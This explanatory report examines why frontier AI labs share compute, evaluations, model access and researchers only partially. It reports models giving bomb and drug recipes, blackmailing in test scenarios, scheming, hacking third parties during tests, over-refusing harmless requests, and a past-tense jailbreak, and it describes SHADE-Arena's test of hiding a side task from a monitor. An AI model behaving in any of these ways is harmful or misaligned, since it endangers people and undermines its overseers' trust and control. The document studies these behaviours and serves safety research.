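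### What a lab gives up when it shares compute

Compute is harder to share than money because the lab gives up whatever it would otherwise have done with the same chips. This opportunity cost can be much higher than the bill.

Suppose a lab gives researchers computing credits with a list price of $1 million, and providing that computing power costs the lab $400,000, mostly for electricity and maintenance. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, the gift costs the lab $400,000. If the lab is turning customers away, it loses $1 million in sales. If it would have used the chips to train a new model, the gift delays that model, which could hurt a company in a close race far more than losing $1 million in sales.

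OpenAI accidentally provided some evidence about which of these cases is realistic. On 7 August 2026, after signs that its new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it required staff to run the model only in more secure environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. Because the other models had been using about three times as much, the rise offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI concluded that compute freed by a safety rule will naturally go to other work.

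This was one company and one kind of training over one week, but it suggests that a frontier lab has very little idle compute to give away because its own teams are always waiting for chips. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If anything, they seem to have been more willing to give up staff than compute.

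Security is another obstacle. A shared cluster is of limited use for studying frontier models unless the labs copy their model weights onto it. Each copy gives thieves another target and more people a chance to leak it, and the lab cannot undo a theft or leak. If the cluster belonged to a rival or a joint body, the lab would also have to trust that organisation's staff and defences. The lab can avoid this by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting outsiders query the model, but much safety research needs deeper access.

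Labs also use different chips. Google trains its models on processors of its own design, OpenAI has relied mostly on Nvidia's, and Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Engineers tailor software to a particular chip, and it may need substantial rewriting to run well on another. An hour on Google's chips is therefore not interchangeable with an hour on Nvidia's, and two labs that promised equal amounts of compute would first have to agree how to count it. AI agents may eventually make the rewriting easy, but in OpenAI's October figures they succeeded without help at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models, compared with 79% for monitoring training runs. Some labs also rent their chips, which limits what they can promise.

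These problems are much smaller for research on small or open-weight models. Nobody needs to protect weights that are already public, and an ordinary cloud provider can supply the chips. The Alignment Project works roughly this way. Transformer reported that its compute came from Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic, and DIGIT put the cloud computing credits at up to £5 million. Amazon already sells cloud computing, so it can easily donate credits. Researchers who receive them can run experiments that most universities couldn't afford. Business Today reported OpenAI's view that the frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on large-scale compute and the most advanced models. If so, a common pool of credits supports work that outsiders could almost do without it, while the most expensive safety research stays inside the labs.

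### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Even within a single company, safety researchers can struggle to get the compute their employer has promised them. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over that period.

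This was a large commitment, but less exact than it sounds. It covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total later tripled, the promised amount would be less than 7% of it. OpenAI also did not specify how much the team would receive each year, so it could have kept its word by supplying a little at first and most of it at the end.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year into its planned four, moving the remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. OpenAI has not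 published figures that would confirm or refute these accounts. They come from people who had left or were unhappy, but they agree with one another.

In August 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This was considerably broader than the original promise, which concerned research on controlling superhuman AI. Company-wide safety efforts can also include filters, tests before release and the monitoring of products already on sale.

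Whether a lab meets a target for safety compute depends heavily on what counts as safety work. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its AI systems added about 20% to the compute used by the monitored activity, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. If a lab monitored everything its models did at that rate, monitoring would use a sixth of the combined compute. If that counted as safety work, the lab could come close to a 20% target without running any experiments on how to make future models safer.

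There are also signs of a shift toward safety. Between 20 July and 6 August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI used most of the compute it had allocated to reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models to test safety and security improvements. Its staff also recorded 77% more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, partly because of new hires and partly because existing researchers moved into those areas. But working weeks don't measure the share of compute used for safety, and two and a half weeks of emergency testing is a poor guide to a normal year.

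OpenAI directed all of this extra effort at its own models and systems. That was sensible, because the failure was its own and nobody else could have repaired its test environments. But this also means a lab's safety spending can grow quickly after an accident without adding anything to a common fund. A joint pool of compute would work only if each lab made its rivals a commitment they could measure, and OpenAI's own safety team apparently could not hold the company to a public promise.

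## Why do labs share test data, model access and risk findings only in part?

Warning a rival about a jailbreak takes almost no money or chips, so cost explains much less of labs' reluctance to share information than of their reluctance to pool funds and compute. They hold back mainly because of what rivals, thieves, courts or customers might do with the information. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that companies still do much of their safety testing in-house.

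### Dangerous test questions

A good test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon is partly a guide to building one. To check whether a model can correct a mistake in growing a dangerous virus, the testers have to describe the mistake precisely and write down the right answer. A lab that sends the test and its answers to five other companies has to trust the security of all five.

Publishing a test also makes it less useful. Developers train models on text from the internet, so once a test's questions and answers are online, later models may memorise them. Suppose a model could work out the answers to 30% of a 200-question test, but has memorised the answers to 50 of the questions. It would get those 50 right, plus about 45 of the other 150, and score 47.5%. Testers would think it considerably more capable than it is. And if a lab trained its model to refuse those particular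 200 questions, the model would look safe even if it still answered slightly different ones.

Test data can still lose its value when labs share it privately. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement lets members use what they receive both to build tests and to train their models to close known safety gaps. If a lab uses the same prompts for both, it learns very little from the test. It could reserve some prompts for testing, but its rivals have no obvious way to check that it did. A lab can also reveal a secret test by running it on a rival's model, because the questions pass through the rival's servers.

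Labs share tests of behaviour more freely. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic was releasing several of these tests for other developers to use. One of them, SHADE-Arena, gives an AI agent an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and checks whether it can complete both without a monitoring model noticing. Publishing this test doesn't teach anyone to make a weapon, although it can still leak into training data.

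Members of the Frontier Model Forum have begun to work together privately on more hazardous material. In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that they had used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The Forum also wants to use the agreement to share tools too sensitive to publish.

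### Access to a rival's model

Giving a rival access to a model risks distillation, or copying the model's abilities from its answers. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, a commentary for investors, pointed out that a safety tester has the answers needed to do this. The risk depends on what the tester asks, since a few thousand conversations about blackmail and bomb-making would be poor training material for a coding assistant. However, testers also learn where a model's safeguards fail, which could help a competitor's sales staff or, if the results leaked, an attacker.

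A dispute in the summer of 2025 showed how hard it is to separate safety testing from competition. On 1 August, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's API access to its Claude models. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send prompts to a model. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while testing GPT-5 before its release. Anthropic considered this a direct violation of its terms, which forbid customers from using its models to develop competing products.

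According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing, and responses to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes her statement and Anthropic's assurance that OpenAI would keep access to Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

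Anthropic tried to withdraw OpenAI's commercial access while leaving its safety access in place. The distinction is reasonable but hard to enforce. If OpenAI finds that Claude handles a question about self-harm better than GPT-5 does, it has learned something about safety and also how to improve its product. Anthropic can see the prompts OpenAI sends, but not what OpenAI does with the answers.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

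Two years earlier, a survey had found support for this sort of scrutiny. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices that labs might adopt, and 51 replied. On average they agreed with all 50, including letting researchers from other labs scrutinise powerful models before release. Support for outside auditors was stronger, at 98%. The sample was small and hand-picked, and respondents could endorse a practice without having to adopt it. The survey is therefore better evidence of what experts wanted than of what labs would accept.

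OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other limited access to models they had already released in June and early July 2025. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their reports on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The testers used the public API, but each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models that would otherwise have blocked the tests. The models kept their safety training. The tests therefore measured the models rather than the finished products, whose filters might stop some of the failures from reaching users.

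Anthropic did most of its testing by giving a version of Claude Opus 4 about 250 starting instructions and having it play users and invent situations for the model under test. The scores for harmful requests came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A second copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging.

Bowman and colleagues concluded that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. They gave recipes for methamphetamine and improvised bombs, often after a simple direct request, when a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) encouraged them to help. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same faults but resisted more. o3 was the most likely to refuse harmless requests, with high scores for inappropriate refusal in about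 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. In a separate set of fictional scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. These figures are not comparable with those for Claude because Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for the two models.

OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude obeyed a developer's instructions over a user's, how well it resisted jailbreaks, how often it invented facts, and whether it schemed, for instance by lying about a task it could not finish. On one test of keeping a password secret, both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores. Claude did less well against jailbreaks and was vulnerable to a surprisingly simple one, in which the user puts a harmful request in the past tense, as if asking about history.

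The tests for invented facts show why a single score can mislead. OpenAI asked the models for details about real people and other hard facts without letting them search the web. The Claude models rarely invented anything, but they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more wrong ones. Which model is safer depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

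To test for scheming, OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. In one scenario, an agent can get access to a restricted tool only by promising not to use it, and then faces a situation where breaking the promise would produce a much better result.

Both companies rightly warned against exact comparisons, since each had built its tests around its own models. Anthropic's main set-up asked models to write their commands to software tools as ordinary text, a format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with it in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also couldn't test o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it lacked a suitable connection to the model. OpenAI's scheming scenarios were instead biased against its own models, because OpenAI and its partner Apollo Research had developed nearly all of them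 by looking for failures in OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Automatic scoring added further errors. When OpenAI's staff read the responses to one set of jailbreaks, they decided that most of Claude's apparent disadvantage came from the grader's mistakes.

The exercise was still useful. OpenAI saw its models in situations it would not have tried itself, such as one where an AI agent could leak evidence of its employer's wrongdoing to journalists. Anthropic found weaknesses in its own tests. OpenAI described the tests as fairly straightforward to run, but Bowman and colleagues thought such exercises took a lot of organising and expected them to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to use would be an easier way to reach more developers.

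The companies also risked little. Customers could already use every model in the exercise, so neither lab revealed a future product. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1, and each could say its newer model did better on some of the faults the tests had found.

A lab can test a competitor's public models without a joint exercise. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, working with researchers from Thinking Machines, ran more than 300,000 scenarios to compare how models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI choose between conflicting principles. The 2025 joint exercise added relaxed filters and let each company correct misunderstandings before publication. Access to a rival's model before release, when its developer could still delay the launch, would be more valuable, but neither lab offered it.

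### Why there was no second round

No repeat of the exercise is publicly known. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to arranging one in 2026, as The Information reported in September, but accounts differ on what happened next. According to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a South Korean report based on that story, the companies and their lawyers were finalising a legally binding agreement early in the year. A person familiar with the talks didn't know whether the companies had concluded it before the Hugging Face breach in July. Both companies declined to comment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the negotiations as still under way. Ehsan wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but this is the weakest of the three accounts because it relies on a podcast's summary of the coverage.

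The proposed terms were cautious. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercially available models and promised not to keep the other's data from the tests. The contract might have made future tests more regular and settled who could use the results, but it would have repeated the 2025 exercise more formally without extending it to unreleased models or a third company.

On 14 September 2026, Elon Musk proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies test one another's models before release. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reported that his rivals had not agreed. Musk argued that competitors would be much more likely to find problems than a company checking its own work. Competitors have the expertise and a motive to look hard, but they also have a motive to exaggerate what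 they find or delay a rival's launch, so a scheme like this would need a neutral party to settle disputes.

The labs have had more contact since then, but cross-testing has not been the focus. In mid-September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been working together for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). On 29 September, six companies, including xAI and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. One of the four commitments listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* is to have an outside party assess the company's safety practices, but none requires a company to let competitors test its models. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. OpenAI has since promised four independent evaluators deep access to its systems, according to ITPro's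 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is probably easier for a lab to accept than testing by a rival, because an evaluator that doesn't sell a competing model has much less to gain from copying one.

### Reports of a lab's own failures

When something goes wrong at one lab, the others may have the same problem. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that an incident during the security company Irregular's tests of an OpenAI model closely resembled one that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. The test environment had internet access, and the companies involved had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. In British safety tests, models took 19 actions in attempts to hack third parties. A lab that heard about the first such case early could have checked whether its own supposedly closed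 test environments had internet access.

A written account of a failure can become evidence in a lawsuit. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its safety record. ITPro reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A case like this gives lawyers at every lab a reason to be careful about what employees write to competitors.

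Cross-testing makes the same issue more acute, because the written warning comes from another lab. Musk argued that a lab would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had warned about it. He presumably saw this as an advantage, since the lab would have a strong reason to listen. Ehsan concluded instead that a lab that volunteers for cross-testing creates a paper trail that its competitors avoid, so the practice is unlikely to last unless a government requires it of every lab.

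This only partly explains the reluctance to share. A lab's own safety team also produces written warnings, and a court can order the company to hand them over. A rival's report would add to those records, although it would be harder to dismiss as one employee's opinion. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted this risk publicly in 2025. The risk would be greater for an unreleased model, because a warning would arrive just as the company was deciding whether to launch.

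Liability can discourage pooling as well as encourage it. In the two-lab example, making labs pay for accidents gave each a reason to contribute to a common fund. The same threat makes it riskier to tell a competitor about a near-miss, a failure that could have caused harm but didn't. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warned that companies will share less if they fear legal liability, penalties from regulators or a competitive disadvantage. It recommended voluntary channels for near-misses and less serious incidents, and ensuring that taking part does not in itself trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members would benefit from such protection, so the advice is not neutral, but the concern is realistic. Lawmakers could protect what a company tells other labs while still requiring it to tell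 victims and regulators what happened.

Concern for reputation also discourages labs from sharing risk findings. Business customers compare suppliers, and a lab that reports ten near-misses may look less safe than one that reports none, even if it only searched more thoroughly. The problem is worse when only some labs report.

### What the Forum's members tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 gives its six members a confidential channel for some of this information. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out what companies could share and what legal protection they needed.

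The agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data). Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and members can share details of likely attackers and their methods. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological or nuclear weapons, attacking computer systems, or acting autonomously in dangerous ways.

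The Forum provides the legal and technical arrangements for sharing information, which recipients may use only for nine safety and security purposes, including detecting attacks, designing evaluations, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. This restriction should reassure a lab that its rivals won't simply use its findings to build better products. In practice, safety and product improvements overlap, since a model that resists manipulation is also easier to sell. The Forum's public descriptions mention no audit of how members use the information they receive and no penalty for withholding findings.

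The Forum's first exchanges, before the agreement took effect, were briefings on material that members were publishing anyway, including several jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models. The Forum made sure that the right researchers at other companies heard about this material. This had some value, because a busy security team can miss an important paper, but no company had to reveal a secret.

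The Frontier Model Forum said that by February 2026 its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this information had helped companies make their models and systems safer. It gave no counts and no example of a fault that one member fixed because of another's warning. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the six companies share information or whether some of them only receive it. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since describing a jailbreak could help attackers, but the Forum could publish totals without that risk.

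Sharing only among members also limits the benefit, because an attacker who fails against their models can try the same technique on another developer's. But six companies that know one another can probably speak more openly than twenty could. In February the Forum planned a trial of sharing with frontier developers outside its membership, and in May it was still working on this.

### Outside threats and inside failures

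In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts at adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. The Forum had published a brief on adversarial distillation on 23 February.

Labs have clear reasons to cooperate on this. If one lab blocks a group of suspicious accounts, the people behind them can open new accounts with another, so a description of how they behave is useful to every lab. Sharing it takes little effort, protects revenue and does not embarrass the sender, who is the victim. In the two-lab game, each lab might get back more than it puts in even if sharing had no safety benefits for anyone else. Sharing may also improve safety, because copies may lack the original's safeguards, but the labs would have wanted to stop the copying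 anyway. Even here they are cautious about competition law, as Meserole's request to Congress for clearer guidance showed.

The distillation case suggests that labs share information about outside threats more readily than about their own failures. Some of the other evidence fits this pattern. Labs face lawsuits over their own failures, while reporting on hostile customers or foreign competitors carries much less legal risk. Labs also exchanged information on distillation in the same year that the proposed cross-testing contract stalled or fell through.

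Jailbreaks don't fit this hypothesis well. A successful jailbreak is a failure of the lab's own safeguards, yet members have exchanged collections of them. They may be willing to do so because jailbreaks feel like outside threats. Someone else carries out the attack, the same technique often works on several companies' models, and nobody expects any model to resist every attempt.

Labs have also made their own failures public. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic disclosed the incident in its own tests, so competitors learned about both. But silence was a poor option for OpenAI, because Hugging Face was an outside victim that could have disclosed the breach itself. The 2025 cross-tests are better evidence against the hypothesis, since neither company had to let the other look for faults and publish them.

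The hypothesis therefore seems roughly right for near-misses and for accidents that only the lab knows about, but too broad for weaknesses that every lab has. Labs may instead share what helps them defend their products and gives nobody a reason to blame them. The public evidence is thin, though, and tends to understate sharing, because outsiders would not know if a lab had confidentially told its rivals about an embarrassing near-miss. The Forum could largely settle the question by publishing how many reports its members make each year and how many concern the sender's own models.

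### Safety research that stays inside

Labs also withhold research that contains nothing hazardous. Bowman and colleagues wrote that companies like Anthropic do much of the field's work on testing whether models are aligned, but publish it only after long delays or not at all. They thought this created blind spots. They work at one of these companies, so there is little reason to doubt their description of the practice.

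The fullest public discussion of why labs withhold safety research is *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with safety researchers. The post is informed speculation, drawing on accounts from current and former lab employees, and is much more tentative about motives than about the secrecy itself. It suggests that ordinary causes such as lack of time probably explain most of the secrecy. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and much useful safety work consists of small engineering improvements that don't seem worth a paper.

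Current and former OpenAI employees have given different accounts of how freely the company publishes its safety work. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of it went unpublished. Leo Gao, who works there, said that most of its research on extreme risks did get published, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, who had left, said he had met resistance on several projects. A former policy researcher found it particularly hard to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. They may all be right, because they worked on different subjects and French-Owen was thinking mostly of practical work against abuse and hate speech.

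Google DeepMind's restrictions were more formal. According to an April 2025 Financial Times report cited in the post, the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Former staff said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Such an embargo could easily cover safety research that also improves a product, even though it isn't specifically about safety. Two senior researchers at Anthropic described a more open policy, in which teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort and the commercial cost.

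According to the post, a lab might profit from keeping a safety technique to itself in several ways. It could advertise itself to business customers as the only safe supplier. It could comply with a future law sooner than its rivals. If the technique worked but cost too much to use, keeping it secret would spare the lab from explaining why it didn't use it. The self-driving car industry is a precedent of sorts. The post cites interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) in which people in that industry described safety knowledge as a private source of competitive advantage.

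There is no direct evidence that a frontier lab has hidden a major safety breakthrough for profit. Publishing good safety research also brings labs recruits and prestige, as Amodei claims it has for Anthropic, which partly offsets the commercial incentive to withhold it. A lab that responded to both incentives would publish work that makes it look responsible and hold back methods that make its products noticeably more reliable, along with problems it hasn't solved. Outside researchers would then have to guess which questions the labs had already answered, and several labs might pay to answer the same one.

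The Forum's agreement could reduce this duplication, but its three categories cover problems. A new training method that makes models more honest does not clearly belong in any of them, so a lab can keep such a method for its own products without breaking the agreement.

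## Why do safety researchers work for one lab at a time?

A lab can choose not to publish a safety method, but the researchers who developed it still know how it works. If they spent six months on a joint team, they would be able to share a great deal that isn't in any paper, but safety researchers mostly work with colleagues from their own company.

### How many people there are

The labs do not publish the size of their safety teams. In March 2026, Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, estimated that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their roughly 11,000 employees. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported the estimate after the companies declined to provide figures.

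Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It included fellows on temporary contracts and people who look for flaws in return for rewards, so not all 373 are staff researchers. But it probably missed employees whose public profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the real one. The estimate also predates OpenAI's shift of staff toward safety after the Hugging Face breach.

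If Anthropic had 119 safety staff, lending ten to a joint project would take away about 8% of them. If it really had twice as many, it would still lose about 4%, and a useful joint project would probably need some of the people Anthropic could least spare.

### What ties a researcher to one employer

Labs require their staff to keep unpublished research, model designs and training methods confidential, and this duty usually continues after they leave. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that, according to Altman, OpenAI removed stricter clauses in May 2024 that had required employees to stay silent and let the company revoke stock options it had already granted.

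The labs enforce confidentiality. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. In October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whose work involved talking to outsiders, announced that OpenAI had fired them too. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that was investigating the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, without giving details, although "talking to METR was my job".

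According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), however, OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their public letter described. The company denied punishing them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Either way, a researcher asked to join a project with another lab now has good reason to want written permission first.

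Employment contracts also usually give the employer ownership of what its staff invent. California law exempts inventions that employees make in their own time with their own equipment, unless they relate to the employer's business, as a lab researcher's safety work nearly always does. If an Anthropic researcher and a Google researcher devised a monitoring technique together, their companies would need to agree on who could patent, use and publish it. Firms routinely settle such terms in joint research, so this is a minor obstacle.

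Shares tie researchers to a lab more strongly. Technology companies commonly grant shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over four years, and an employee who leaves early loses the unvested ones. Someone with a $4 million grant that vests evenly would give up $2.5 million by leaving after 18 months. Temporarily lending a researcher to a joint team avoids this loss, because the researcher stays on the lab's payroll. But the researcher would then be examining a competitor's models while owning shares in their own lab.

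A visitor would also lack the internal security clearance that labs require for their most sensitive models, and would not know the company's systems. Much of a safety researcher's expertise comes from experience and is hard to write down, such as knowing which records are incomplete, which alarms are usually false and which engineer to ask. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation but needed six days over three visits. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the two groups had pointed out gaps.

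### Why the labs cannot call a truce

Joint work would introduce a lab's best researchers to its competitors' recruiters. The labs could protect themselves by promising not to hire one another's staff, but in the United States such a promise can be a serious violation of antitrust law. The government considers a no-hire agreement that serves no wider collaboration illegal whatever its benefits, so arguing that it helped AI safety would be a poor defence.

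Silicon Valley companies have agreed before to limit how they recruit each other's employees. In September 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over such agreements between pairs of companies. Apple and Google, for example, had agreed not to cold-call each other's employees, so those employees heard about fewer better-paid jobs. The six companies settled without paying a fine and accepted a five-year ban on such agreements.

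Employees then sued for lost wages in a class action covering about 64,000 people. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm paid $20 million. Judge Lucy Koh rejected the other four companies' first offer of $324.5 million as too low, and in 2015 she approved a settlement of $415 million. Together the settlements came to about $6,800 per employee before legal fees.

In 2016 the Department of Justice warned that it would prosecute bare no-poaching agreements as crimes. It has lost most of the cases that went to trial, but few lawyers would want to test the law again on behalf of Google. Labs in California also can't forbid their staff to join a competitor, because the state's courts will not enforce non-compete clauses against ordinary employees. English courts will enforce reasonable ones, which could bind Google DeepMind's staff in London.

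The 2010 settlement still let companies working together on a legitimate project agree not to recruit the employees directly involved, if the restriction was reasonably necessary and had an end date. A joint safety team could probably use a clause like this, so the legal ban on general agreements not to recruit is a weak reason for having no joint team.

A general truce might also make the labs less careful. Safety researchers have some power over their employer if they can leave for a rival. Amodei credits competition for recruits with spreading good practices, and that competition depends on researchers being free to move.

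### Where people go when they leave

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. WSFL's *AI safety shake-up* reported that they cited concerns about OpenAI's governance. Several had helped develop methods that both companies went on to use. Amodei, for instance, co-wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which showed how to train an AI system by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer. Anyone could read the paper, but the founders also brought experience of making such methods work on large models.

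After OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up, its leaders went to different companies. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in August 2024 and had left for Thinking Machines by February 2025. Others have gone to organisations that don't build frontier models. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a non-profit that develops standards for auditing AI companies. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding framework had 47 co-authors and defined four levels of assurance that an audit could provide.

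These moves spread general skills well. A researcher who has learned to design good tests for deception can do so elsewhere without revealing any secrets. But unpublished results, code and data have to stay behind, so the new employer may pay to repeat work the old one has done. The old team may also lose the person who understood a half-finished project. And each move brings knowledge to only one new employer, while a joint team could share what it learned with every lab that took part.

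Start-ups have another drawback if they build frontier models themselves. Anthropic's founders created a second large group of safety researchers, but they also created another competitor. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually mean more danger. AVERI doesn't have this drawback, and its work can help several labs at once, although it depends on them for access to anything confidential.

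No one has reliably measured whether the gains from researchers moving between labs outweigh the losses. Moves probably help most with techniques that a few people can rebuild from memory, and do the most harm to long projects that rely on one company's data. They are a poor substitute for planned cooperation, because people often leave over a quarrel or for a better offer, and these reasons have little to do with where their knowledge would be most useful.

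### Papers and fellowships

Researchers at different labs sometimes write papers together. OpenAI and DeepMind collaborated on the 2017 paper on human preferences. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which urged developers to preserve their ability to read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The paper presented a shared position, so the researchers could contribute without giving one another access to their employers' systems.

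Its two lead authors were working outside the frontier labs at the time and later joined OpenAI. When OpenAI dismissed Balesni, he was doing "cross-company work" on its commitments to keep models monitorable, according to the researchers' letter quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The letter also said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Following up a joint paper inside a company may be riskier for a researcher than signing it.

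Fellowships avoid some of these problems because they take people who don't yet work for a lab. In MATS, an independent training programme, researchers from several labs and non-profits mentor newcomers to AI safety. The fellows learn how people at different organisations approach a problem, and many later join a lab. But they are beginners who mostly study public models, so a fellowship transfers little of what experienced staff know about their employers' unreleased systems.

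### Outside evaluators with an employee's access

The closest substitute for joint staff is an outside team that works inside a lab. METR has done this for several years, at first on very restrictive terms. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that confidentiality agreements covered METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude, and that METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the labs.

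By the summer of 2026 the terms were somewhat better. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

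On 12 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trained its models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Altman called the promise a great idea and wrote that OpenAI "will do the same", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.

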